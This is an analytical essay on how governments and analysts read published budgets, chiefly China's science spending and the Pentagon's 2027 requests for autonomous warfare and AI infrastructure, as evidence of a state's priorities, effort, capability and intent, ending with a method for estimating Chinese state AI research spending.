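# Reading state AI research budgets as signals of strategic intent

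## What public spending can reveal about a state's aims

Governments publish what they plan to spend on science, defence and artificial intelligence (AI). Other governments, intelligence services, research institutes and journalists read the figures, hoping to learn what a rival state wants and how hard it is working to get it. This practice is older than AI. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo points out that American debates about the Soviet threat centred for decades on disputes over Soviet military strength. But a budget only lists sums under headings, so readers have to infer the state's aims in several steps, some much safer than others.

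One figure in China's 2026 budget can be read in several ways. The budget sets aside 426.42 billion yuan (about $62 billion) of central government money for science and technology, 10 percent more than in 2025. *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year* (Wang, 2026) describes this as the fastest growth among the major categories, compared with 5.5 percent for central spending as a whole, and explains it as part of a push for technological self-reliance. A foreign defence ministry might see preparation for a long contest over technology, including military technology. Yet a country that relied on foreign suppliers for critical parts would make the same increase if it wanted only to end that reliance. *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances*, from the German research institute MERICS, supports a more cautious reading. At face value, the central targets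 put science and defence ahead of social security, but they leave out local budgets, and MERICS finds public finances strained enough to cast doubt on large increases in later years.

According to 刘 (2026), in *同比增长1.5%！前七个月我国科学技术支出5408亿元*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, all levels of government together spent 540.8 billion yuan on science and technology from January to July, only 1.5 percent more than a year earlier. This figure and the 10 percent growth rate can both be right, since the 10 percent is a full-year plan for the central government and the 1.5 percent is based on what central and local governments actually paid. If central spending did grow by 10 percent over those months and made up about a third of the total, local spending must have fallen by almost 3 percent. Beijing would then be pushing harder while the provinces cut back. Alternatively, the central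 money may not have gone out yet. Neither figure counts AI separately, so the amount spent on AI remains unclear.

### Priority, effort, capability and intent

An observer might use a budget to infer a government's priorities (what it favors over other things), its effort (how much it spends), the capability that results, or its intent (what the spending is for). The evidence gets weaker in that order, because each inference requires some fact that the previous one did not.

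The budget shows the state's priorities almost directly. One ministry drew up all the lines in the same year and by the same rules, so they can be meaningfully compared. But which priority ranks higher depends on the measure. Zhao (2026), in *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan, up 7%*, reported that defence was to grow by 7 percent in the same budget, to 1.91 trillion yuan. Science had the higher growth rate, but defence was allotted far more new money, roughly 125 billion yuan to science's 39 billion.

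Measuring a country's effort requires a complete count of spending, which a central budget does not provide. According to official statistics for 2025 in Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026), local governments supplied 66.1 percent of public spending on science and technology, and companies accounted for 77.4 percent of all the country's spending on research and development. Figures for central spending also differ. A 10 percent rise to 426 billion yuan implies that Beijing spent about 388 billion in 2025, while the statistics bureau counted 447 billion, presumably because it includes more kinds of spending.

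Some public money sits outside the budget, which is why BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, warns that the budget alone cannot give a comprehensive picture of Chinese fiscal policy. For AI, the important case is the guidance fund, a state-backed investment fund that pledges some public money and seeks much more from other investors. According to the summary in *加紧培育壮大新动能 中央本级科技支出预算增长10%* (刘, 2026), the finance ministry's mid-year report lists a national AI industry investment fund among the vehicles the ministry uses to draw private capital into the field.

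Capability depends on how well and how quickly a state turns money into working systems. In its November 2026 *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the US Senate Appropriations Committee, which drafts the yearly spending bills, recommends what it calls the largest annual discretionary investment in national defence in US history, in real terms. The same pages list low stocks of munitions, limited industrial capacity and slow buying of new technology. Of the improvements it wants, the committee writes: "None will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone." Two states with equal AI budgets could therefore end up with very different capabilities, and an outsider who infers capability from spending has to guess how efficiently each state's institutions work, which few outsiders have seen firsthand.

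Intent is harder still to infer, because one capability can serve many purposes. This is especially true of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems that developers adapt to many tasks. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that such models lower the cost of turning civilian systems to military use, which makes it hard to tell why another state is developing them. A budget line for computing power rules out very few purposes, fewer than one for submarines does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may not share the aims of the state where they are based, so spending inside a country may not reflect its policy at all.

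Even a perfect count of a state's capabilities would not establish its intent. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars who argue that President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban missile crisis was how far the Soviet Union would go, and that no estimate of the number of missiles in Cuba could answer it. Intent also doesn't always depend on capability, since a government that spends heavily on a project that fails has still shown that it wanted the intended result.

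### From plan to delivered system

Public money goes through several stages before it pays for a laboratory or a weapon, and a headline figure may come from any of them. The stages below follow US practice.

| Stage | Who controls it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Political leaders and ministries | They want others to regard this as an aim; no money has to follow |
| Request | The president and the agencies | The executive would spend this sum if the legislature agreed |
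| Appropriation | The legislature | An agency has the legal power to commit the sum |
| Obligation | The agency, within limits set by the White House budget office | The state has bound itself to pay, for instance by signing a contract |
| Outlay | The agency and the treasury | The money has left the government |
| Delivered system | Contractors, laboratories and the armed forces | Something exists, and users can find out whether it works |

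The gaps between budget stages can be large, and an outsider can easily misread them. For example, the administration sought $17 billion for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, in the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut that sum sharply in its draft bill in November 2026. The committee objected to the kind of funding. The administration had counted on mandatory funding from a one-time reconciliation bill (a law that can pass the Senate by simple majority under special budget rules), while the committee preferred discretionary funding, which Congress grants in yearly appropriations acts. According to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, the bill moved nearly $69 billion across the department from mandatory to discretionary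 funding, including $9.4 billion for Golden Dome. A foreign analyst who saw only the cut could have inferred that American interest was cooling, when the committee wanted to give the programme steadier funding.

None of this was law yet. On 23 November, more than seven weeks into the fiscal year, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress still had to settle the year's appropriations and was "out of time" for reconciliation. He thought it would probably end up closer to $1 trillion for defence.

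Even an enacted appropriation only permits an agency to spend money and doesn't show that it has done so. GAO (2005), the audit office of the US Congress, calls this permission budget authority, the legal power to take on obligations that lead to payments now or later. The Antideficiency Act, which Protect Democracy's *Using OMB's Apportionment Website* summarises, forbids agencies to commit money before Congress has granted it or beyond the amount available. The White House's Office of Management and Budget also apportions the money, dividing it by quarter, activity or project. GAO's *Budget Glossary* (2005) explains that these divisions limit what an agency may commit, and that officials may hold some money in reserve. Some appropriations also last for several years. An agency that signs few contracts in one year may therefore be slow, careful or losing interest, and the total alone doesn't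 show which.

Later stages of the spending process give stronger evidence of a state's aims, but the evidence is older. A payment shows that the work went ahead, or at least that it was billed, but a payment made in 2026 may come from a 2023 contract and reflect the aims of a government that has since left office. A new plan is more current but is weaker evidence, because a government can write one at almost no expense.

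In China, outsiders cannot compare what an agency requested with what it received, a comparison that is very informative in Washington, because ministries and party bodies bargain in private before the budget reaches the legislature. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), which also contains the draft budgets for 2026, went before that legislature, the National People's Congress, on 5 March. The Congress approved it on 12 March, the date given in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). Outsiders can still compare planned spending with actual payments, which matters more because they cannot see the original requests.

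### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about what a state will do. A signal is an act or statement meant to change what an observer believes. An index is evidence that observers believe because they think the sender is unable, or unlikely, to manipulate it. Snyder's survey of Jervis's work, *Robert Jervis*, explains that signals are cheap, whereas an index is too costly, or too integral to what the state is, to fake. Later writers more often use the terms "cheap talk" and "costly signals". A minister's speech about peaceful AI is a signal in Jervis's sense, while the electricity that a country's data centres use is closer to an index.

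A budget is both evidence of a state's aims and a message written for an audience. It is evidence to the extent that the money is real, because yuan spent on AI laboratories cannot also pay for hospitals, and few governments would move billions merely to make an impression. The message may have more than one audience. The Senate committee's statement names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries and gives deterring them as a reason for the total. It also compares defence spending with the Cold War average as a share of national income, criticizes past administrations for requests that fell behind inflation, and calls for "steady, predictable, and consistent" increases, which matter a good deal to a contractor deciding whether to build a factory. These latter passages are part of a debate among Americans, so a reader in Beijing who took the whole statement as a message to China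 would mistake that debate for a threat.

China's presentation of its budget similarly serves two purposes. Writing in the state-run *China Daily*, Zhao described the 7 percent rise in defence spending as part of an eleven-year run of single-digit growth and noted that it was the lowest rate since 2021. Both descriptions make the extra 125 billion yuan look modest.

Whether something counts as an index also depends on what the observer believes. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest. An analyst who believes that troubled governments start wars to distract their people will treat unrest in a rival state as evidence of aggressive intent, while a colleague who rejects that theory will ignore it. Similarly, someone who treats a budget as an index must already hold some view about what sort of government spends in this way.

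In the 1930s, British ministers had to judge how Hitler would interpret their military spending. Jervis recounts in *Deterrence and Perception* that one camp wanted to keep this spending fairly low, partly because they thought a stable economy would itself deter him. Churchill wanted a very large army, also to deter him. Neither camp did all it could to learn how Hitler saw the matter.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another, by dividing the probability of the evidence under the first by its probability under the second. If a government seeking military dominance and a government seeking economic growth were equally likely to raise their AI budgets by a tenth, the ratio would be 1, and the rise would give no reason to favour either explanation. American intelligence tried something similar during the Cold War, when Ramsey and Boerner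 tried to quantify, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, how far patterns of indicators pointed to different types of hostile action.

### The security dilemma

Misreading a budget matters more because states often cannot protect themselves without alarming one another. In this security dilemma, steps that make one state safer make others less safe, so rivals who want only security may still arm against each other and even fight. In Snyder's account, Jervis showed that the dilemma is not universal. It eases where defence is easier or cheaper than attack, and most where observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That distinction looks hard to draw for AI. Hickey's argument is about a different distinction, between civilian and military uses, but observers face much the same difficulty.

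A government that reads too much into a rival's AI budget can help create the danger it fears. It raises its own spending, and the rival sees the increase but not the fear behind it. Yarhi-Milo quotes the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that a build-up can convince an adversary that the state is "inherently more dangerous" than it had believed and wants to expand for reasons other than security. Leaders' biases make this worse. Snyder writes that leaders tend to overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they do, and to underestimate how far those opponents are reacting to them. Jervis found that leaders also generally believe their own intentions are clear, especially when they have no wish to expand. As a result, the other side's alarm looks to them like pretence.

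Reading too little into a build-up is also dangerous, and the standard example is again the 1930s. Germany's forces were vastly inferior to Britain's until an unprecedented expansion in the mid-to-late 1930s shifted the balance. Yarhi-Milo remarks that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British leaders had understood the scope of Nazi intentions. A government that mistakes such a build-up for ordinary modernisation loses years in which it could have prepared. Advice to "be cautious" is of little use here, because a government worried about starting an arms race would spend less, while one worried about losing it would spend more.

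The conclusions drawn from a budget may depend as much on who reads it as on what it contains. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British views of Nazi Germany and on American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. Intelligence organisations relied on the adversary's military inventory, which they could count and track over time. Leaders relied more on their own theories and on vivid impressions, such as those formed in meetings with the adversary's leaders, and sometimes disregarded actions that involved sacrifice or risk for the adversary. She did not try to establish which group judged the adversary correctly. Her evidence concerns weapons rather than research money, but budgets can be counted in the same way, and an agency with good spending data will be tempted to infer intentions from it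 even when the data cannot support the inference.

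## Reading a published budget line by line

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software that lets them work together. The office had received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* puts the increase at 24,070 percent, and The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare* notes that the request exceeds the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps. Most of the money depended on a law that Congress had not yet written, and by late November the bills before Congress contained only a small fraction of it. A foreign ministry that saw only the size of the request might conclude that the United States was rebuilding its forces around autonomous weapons.

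The office goes by different names in different sources, but a search for its acronym finds all of them. The House Appropriations Committee calls it the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, its Senate counterpart writes "Working Group", and The Cipher Brief uses "Departmental Autonomous Warfighting Group".

### Splitting the headline

The Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding and $350 billion in mandatory funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was discretionary. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 percent, was mandatory and needed a new reconciliation bill.

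According to Breaking Defense, acting comptroller Jules Hurst told reporters that the department made this choice because mandatory money gives it more freedom over when to obligate the funds and suits both one-time increases and fast-changing technology. These reasons are sensible, but they also make the request weaker evidence of a lasting commitment. Breaking Defense thought 2027 could be a one-year surge. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) leaned the other way because the Pentagon was also planning a permanent command for autonomous warfare, though it warned that nearly all the new money depended on the reconciliation bill. The $1 billion is the better guide to what officials were ready to fund through the ordinary yearly process, and it was still more than four times the 2026 sum.

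The headline also compares amounts that cover different lengths of time. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), a commentary, explains that DAWG would have up to five years to obligate the mandatory money because it lacked the contracting officers, lawyers and managers to commit so much in one year. Spread evenly over five years, $53.6 billion is $10.7 billion a year. That is about a fifth of the Marine Corps request and about 47 times DAWG's 2026 budget, rather than the 242 times the headline implies.

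The next step is to see what the money would buy. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Pentagon's current secondary name, divides the $53.6 billion as follows.

| Part | $ billion | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and industrial demand signal | 16.85 | 31% | Unmanned systems for air, land, sea and undersea use |
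| Counter-drone defence | 14.40 | 27% | Protection against drones at more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.53 | 25% | Leased sites, container platforms and transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | 8% | Software and interfaces that let machines operate together |
| Force generation | 4.32 | 8% | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |

Only about 8 percent of the money, $4.5 billion, is labeled as autonomy. That share doesn't measure AI spending, because a drone bought under the first heading may carry steering software, and an interceptor may use AI to find its target. Still, $4.5 billion is about twenty times DAWG's entire 2026 budget, so the interest in autonomy is real even by this narrower count.

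How the money is divided is also evidence of intent. More than a quarter would protect sites from other people's drones, which gives a rival less reason for fear than buying attack drones would, although a well-protected base can also support an attack. The largest heading includes the words "industrial demand signal" because the Pentagon also wanted manufacturers to see the sum and build factories.

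### The documents under the headline

A reader who wants more detail has to consult several layers of documents. The Pentagon lists everything it wants to buy in the P-1 and its research programmes in the R-1. The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) goes to the oversight committees of Congress with the president's budget, and the public can download it. Each service or agency also produces justification books, which explain what a line is for, what it cost in earlier years and what the next year's money would do.

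The basic unit in the research books is the program element, a numbered package of related work. HigherGov's *Digital Warfare Office* describes element 0604027N, for which the Navy requested $151.3 million in fiscal 2026. It belongs to the Navy's research account and the budget activity for advanced components and prototypes. The description mentions secure communications, AI and decision support tools but doesn't give a separate amount for each. An analyst who searches the books for "artificial intelligence" will find this element but must either overstate AI spending by counting all $151.3 million or understate it by counting none.

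The budget category can also mislead readers about what the money buys. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon requested all $54.6 billion for DAWG as research and development money. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney explained that officials can buy items with such money, though they typically don't buy large lots of one thing. Anyone who uses research spending to measure scientific effort would therefore count leased warehouses and shipping containers.

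The columns need as much care as the rows, because a single row can give several different growth rates. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) shows $144.9 billion of discretionary research funding for 2026, plus $65.5 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend from the 2025 reconciliation law. For 2027 it shows requests for $218.8 billion in discretionary funding and $124.9 billion in mandatory funding. Discretionary funding therefore grows by 51 percent, and the total grows by 63 percent. But if no new reconciliation bill passes, the right comparison is between the full $210.4 billion for 2026 and $218.8 billion for 2027, which is growth of 4 percent.

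In its explanatory statement on the 2027 bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee notes that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the money from the 2025 law almost a year after Congress passed it. Some of the money listed under 2026 in the R-1 may therefore not go into contracts until much later.

A justification book usually also gives planned sums for the years after the request year, taken from the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan. A line that jumps in 2027 and falls back in 2028 looks like a single purchase, while one that stays high shows that officials expect to keep paying, although the later sums are not binding. The Senate Appropriations Committee wants the department to use this plan to show industry a stable spending profile. The committee calls it "at best, a contradiction in terms" that the administration instead requested $43.4 billion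 in one-time mandatory money to start multi-year munitions contracts.

New labels can also mislead readers, as Golden Dome had already shown. Bloomberg Government's *Golden Dome Funds Hide in Fiscal 2026 Missile Defense Line Items* (January 2026) found dozens of missile defence lines worth about $36 billion in the funding documents, but few mentions of the name. The Pentagon seemed to be using it as a catch-all for work already under way or planned. A reader searching for the label would have found very little, but counting every missile defence line as Golden Dome would have meant treating old programmes as new.

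Some of the books may also be missing. MeriTalk reported that when lawmakers introduced the fiscal 2026 defence bill, the Army was the only service that had released a full set. The Air Force had published an overview, and the Navy had published part of its material. An outsider who found nothing on a Navy AI project that summer could not have known whether the project was secret or the document was late.

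### The lines labelled AI

The request for "sovereign AI infrastructure" was $46.0 billion, all of it mandatory funding, and was nearly as large as the request for drones. The Department of War says it would use the money to replace scattered clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems, with a planned network of computing centres in the United States and abroad, along with portable units for troops in the field.

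The description stresses government ownership but also allows for facilities that contractors own and operate, so "sovereign" does not necessarily mean that the state would own everything. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* cites a Pentagon official who said the infrastructure would support the growth of AI across the whole federal government. Some of the money would thus consolidate existing military computing, and some would serve civilian agencies.

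The detailed documents show how a single headline sum can be spread over several lines. DefenseScoop found $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres and supercomputers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* identified a P-1 line named "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", but for only $4.2 billion. An analyst who stopped at that line would have understated the request by a factor of eleven. A procurement book from the Department of War (2026) lists $30.5 billion in mandatory funds, which would match the AI Arsenal plus $1 billion for a new investment fund. If the $29.5 billion and the $4.2 billion don't overlap, the remaining $12.3 billion or so of the headline sum is probably in other accounts, such as research or operations.

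Defence Blog also notes that the $4.2 billion line had no money in 2025 or 2026. The budget line is therefore new, but the Pentagon's own complaint about scattered GPU clusters means it had already been buying the chips under other headings. Defence Blog nonetheless treats the programme as having no precursor.

The section's last two AI lines are smaller. One is $500 million for demonstration projects, such as AI for maintenance and for intelligence reports. The other is $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence". The Department of War says only that this money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and that details are available at a higher classification.

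The same notice about classification appears elsewhere in the document beside a Navy fighter, an air-to-air missile and a satellite radar system. The Pentagon keeps details of many advanced programmes secret, so secrecy about this one is little evidence that its purpose is frightening, such as cyber weapons or the command of nuclear forces, rather than routine. The amount is still worth recording, since it makes up 2.3 percent of the $102.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomy and AI together, but the purpose is best left blank. Totals that look open can also include classified work, since the director of DAWG says that all of the systems his office works on are classified.

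### How well the United States counts its own AI spending

The total requested for AI depends on what is counted. The three lines with AI in their names add up to $48.9 billion. According to DefenseScoop, the budget documents give $58.5 billion for AI together with a project that links the sensors and commanders of all the services. Adding the drone money to the three AI lines gives $102.5 billion. Someone who wanted to make the American effort look large or small could choose the figure that did so and cite an official document for it.

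All of these figures may also miss software that units buy out of their running costs. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) writes that most AI software for military headquarters is bought from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, repairs and flying hours. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software, and he was arguing for a dedicated budget line, but his description of the accounts doesn't depend on that argument. He notes that an emergency request in June for $87.6 billion contained no dedicated money for AI software, and that the nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" with no further detail. A foreign reader could mistake the missing line for a lack of interest, when the purchases were competing with flying hours for money in an account that doesn't mention AI.

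Official counts from outside the budget process have similar limits. GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon had identified at least 685 AI projects by April 2021 but still lacked a full plan for completing its inventory. A project count also doesn't measure spending, since a student competition and a targeting system each count as one project.

The federal NITRD program, which coordinates computing research across agencies, publishes yearly totals for AI research. Agencies report their own figures, which include AI as a separate category and AI work within other categories, such as robotics, so the total depends on what each agency counts as AI. It covers only research, leaving out finished systems and the cost of running them. The total can show whether civilian science agencies are moving toward AI, but it was not designed to measure military effort.

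The Pentagon failed its ninth audit in November, and Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that the department hopes to have clean books in 2028. If it cannot yet fully account for its money to auditors, foreign analysts should not expect to find an exact AI total in its publications.

### What Congress did with the request

Doubts about the reconciliation bill arose within weeks. On 9 June, Insinna (2026) reported in *'Not an option'* that two leading Republican appropriators, Senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, did not expect another reconciliation bill with defence money to pass. The next day, the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) gave $1 billion to DAWG, exactly its discretionary request, and $1.4 billion to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defence against drones.

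The House summary gives no sum for sovereign AI infrastructure. The treatment of Golden Dome, one of the president's favourite projects, suggests that this was because of the type of funding requested rather than opposition to the project. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary* states that the bill included the $398 million in discretionary money requested for a new Golden Dome fund and left out the $17.1 billion requested as mandatory. The bill covered discretionary funding, and all of the AI infrastructure money was requested as mandatory. The House did take some interest in AI infrastructure, as Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reported that its bill now required scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases.

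By mid-June the Pentagon was discussing what to do if the bill failed. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said it would put low-cost drones first, and Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to do so. An outside reader can learn more from such a cut than from another large request, because the ministry would be giving up aircraft or ships it values. At that point, though, the Pentagon had only said it would consider the trade.

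In July the plan shrank. *Mike Rogers supports reconciliation package to fund the military* (Yaffee, 2026) reports that a new $95 billion framework included only $73 billion for defence and intelligence, about a fifth of what the Pentagon had wanted for itself. *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push* (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026) reports that some of the resistance came from defence hawks who thought the sum far too small. A count of supporters and opponents would have mistaken these hawks for opponents of defence spending.

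DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, told a conference in September that he did not know whether he would get the full amount. *‘Truly concerns me’* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported his fear that the programme would lose momentum without some of the money. Plans for the organisation nevertheless grew on 30 September, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that would bring together the drone efforts of all the services. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the command's start-up money was to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill.

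Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said on 18 November that the $350 billion was "not gonna happen" (The Hill, *Top Republican says $350 billion defense reconciliation topline is 'not gonna happen'*, 2026). He added that a smaller bill might still be possible, but Newsroom America quotes him as saying that it would have to address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Paying for recent fighting would then come before AI data centres.

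Others made similar forecasts. Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that House Republicans considered the bill dead without matching spending cuts, and that they had 16 session days left before Democrats took control of the House. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, still called reconciliation an option.

The Senate's draft, published the same week, kept part of the request by including an additional $3 billion for DAWG in the nearly $69 billion that it made discretionary. If this is in addition to the $1 billion already requested as discretionary money, DAWG would have $4 billion, about 18 times its 2026 budget and 7 percent of the original headline figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee spread the drone money across the military services, so a reader who looks only for a DAWG line may not find all of it.

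The AI infrastructure request fared worse. The committee's summary lists the largest items it funded that had been requested as mandatory spending or that it added for drones: $40.6 billion for new munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and $5 billion for DAWG and the counter-drone task force. These total about $61 billion. If all of it came out of the $69 billion, about $8 billion remained for everything else, less than a fifth of the $46.0 billion requested for sovereign AI infrastructure. Most of that request therefore still depended on a reconciliation bill that few in Congress expected to pass, and the Senate draft was not yet law either.

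The Pentagon went on building the command regardless. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The memo supports the view that autonomous warfare was a high priority for the Pentagon's leaders, but it can't supply the drones.

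### What a foreign reader would have got wrong

An analyst in Beijing reporting on American intentions after each of these events would have erred in different directions over the course of the year.

| Date | What the analyst saw | Tempting conclusion | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $54.6 billion requested for DAWG | Spending on autonomous warfare will rise 242-fold next year | 98 percent needed a separate law and could be spread over five years |
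| June | $1 billion in the House bill, no sum for AI infrastructure | Congress has rejected the plan | The bill dealt with discretionary money, and DAWG got all it had asked for there |
| July | A framework with $73 billion for defence and intelligence | Congress wants a smaller build-up | Some opponents wanted much more |
| September | A new command for autonomous warfare | The money must be secure | The start-up funds depended on the same bill |
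| November | The $350 billion "not gonna happen" | The Americans are giving up | The Senate draft offered DAWG many times its 2026 budget, as steadier money |

An analyst who counted only discretionary money in April would have forecast $1 billion for DAWG. The Senate draft has $4 billion, four times that forecast, while the headline figure was nearly fourteen times the draft amount. Counting only discretionary money won't always be more accurate. In 2025 Congress passed a reconciliation law with large sums for defence, which a reader who ignored mandatory requests would have missed.

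Golden Dome received $23 billion from the 2025 law. According to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome got $23 billion* (2026), the Pentagon still had not given lawmakers a complete account of how it would spend the money six months later, so an analyst who knew the total could not have said what it was for.

The April request also leaves the Pentagon's own priorities unclear. Hurst said that officials had put many high priorities into the mandatory part. That may be the whole explanation, but they may also have put popular projects there to give Congress a reason to pass a doubtful bill, or chosen the projects they were most willing to lose. Michael's talk of cutting conventional weapons to protect drones is evidence against that last explanation. Officials made no similar statement about the AI data centres, so the case for treating them as an equally firm priority is weaker, despite the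 similar sum.

### Replicator, from announcement to delivery

Replicator, DAWG's predecessor, shows that an announcement can mislead in the same way as a budget request. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the initiative would field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger forces. The number, deadline and named rival made it look like a serious commitment.

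The Pentagon's drone programme had no budget line of its own. As Defense One recounts, officials had to keep reprogramming funds, or shifting money that Congress had granted for other purposes. The drones they chose had persistent technical faults, fitted poorly into existing command systems and cost too much to build in large numbers. Some of the systems on offer were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The Pentagon also failed to buy software that could direct large groups of different drones. Congress grew frustrated when it could not find out what the drones would cost over their lifetimes. By 2025 the programme was struggling, and late that year the Pentagon dissolved it into DAWG.

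A Chinese planner who assumed in 2023 that thousands of new drones would soon be ready in the Pacific would have prepared for a force that was arriving late, if at all. The budget documents gave reason for doubt, because a project funded with reprogrammed money has to secure its funding repeatedly. Yet the planner would have been equally wrong to conclude that the Americans had lost interest, because after the institution failed, they pursued the same aim through a new office and requested 242 times that office's first budget.

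DAWG was supposed to correct these faults with its own money and more attention to software. The 2027 request would have given it an enormous budget, but Defense One points out that the armed forces still had no settled doctrine for using drone swarms. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether DAWG does better, because Marks declines to discuss its classified systems. They may have to rely on demonstrations and use in war until someone publishes a count.

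### A checklist for the next headline

1. Find the stage. Is the sum a request, a draft bill, an appropriation, an obligation or an outlay?
2. Separate discretionary from mandatory money, and ask what happens to the total if the mandatory part fails.
3. Find out how many years the agency has to obligate the money before comparing it with a single year.
4. Open the parts and work out how much of the sum fits its label.
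5. Check the same line in earlier years, then look for the same work under older names.
6. Write down classified sums without guessing at their purpose.
7. When a bill leaves something out, find out whether that kind of bill could have included it.
8. Compare the promise with what the last programme of its kind delivered.
9. Date the judgement, and name the vote or document that would change it.

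## Estimating AI spending where no figure is published

An analyst can follow the American drone money through requests and draft bills because the Pentagon gave it a separate budget line. China's published accounts have no line for AI. The Ministry of Finance reports science and technology spending under a few broad headings, and the military research budget is secret. Analysts therefore have to estimate Chinese state spending on AI, usually by multiplying a published total by the share they think goes to AI.

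*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a CSET paper, estimated that the Chinese state probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development (R&D) in 2018, and at most about $10 billion. The estimate is long out of date, but the method is still worth following closely because the paper sets out each assumption, so a reader can change one and see how the estimate changes.

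### From science spending to AI spending

The ministry reported that central and local governments spent 832.7 billion yuan on science and technology in 2018. Of this, 64.9 billion went to basic research and 371.8 billion to applied research and experimental development. For each category, Acharya and Arnold picked a funding programme that publishes project descriptions, measured how much of it concerned AI, and assumed that the same share held for all spending in that category.

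For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's largest funder of such work. They searched the titles and abstracts of its 2018 grants for twenty terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the total grant money. In the foundation's own figures for its main programme, AI alone accounted for 1.2 percent, and AI and automation together for 3.2 percent. Acharya and Arnold settled on an estimate of 1 to 3 percent.

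The estimate for applied work used the National Key R&D Programs, which fund projects on practical problems and publish calls for proposals. It put AI's share of these programs at 3 to 10 percent.

The military estimate required more guesswork. The ministry's total for science and technology exceeds the sum of its headings by 308.8 billion yuan. Following an earlier study by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, Acharya and Arnold presumed that at least some of this unexplained money was military, and that about 60 percent of the military money paid for R&D. If all the unexplained money was military, which they thought highly unlikely, the armed forces had about 185 billion yuan for R&D. They had no evidence that the armed forces favoured AI more or less than civilian agencies did, so they assumed that AI's share was 1 to 10 percent. Contract notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed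 forces, can show some of what it buys, but they can't be totalled to get its research budget.

| Part | R&D spending, billion yuan | AI share | AI spending, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Military | at most 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 |

The total comes to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion at 6.9 yuan to the dollar, a rate that ignores how much more a yuan buys in China. Acharya and Arnold have "very low certainty" in this estimate and ask readers to treat it only as an order of magnitude. But they have moderate to high confidence that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year.

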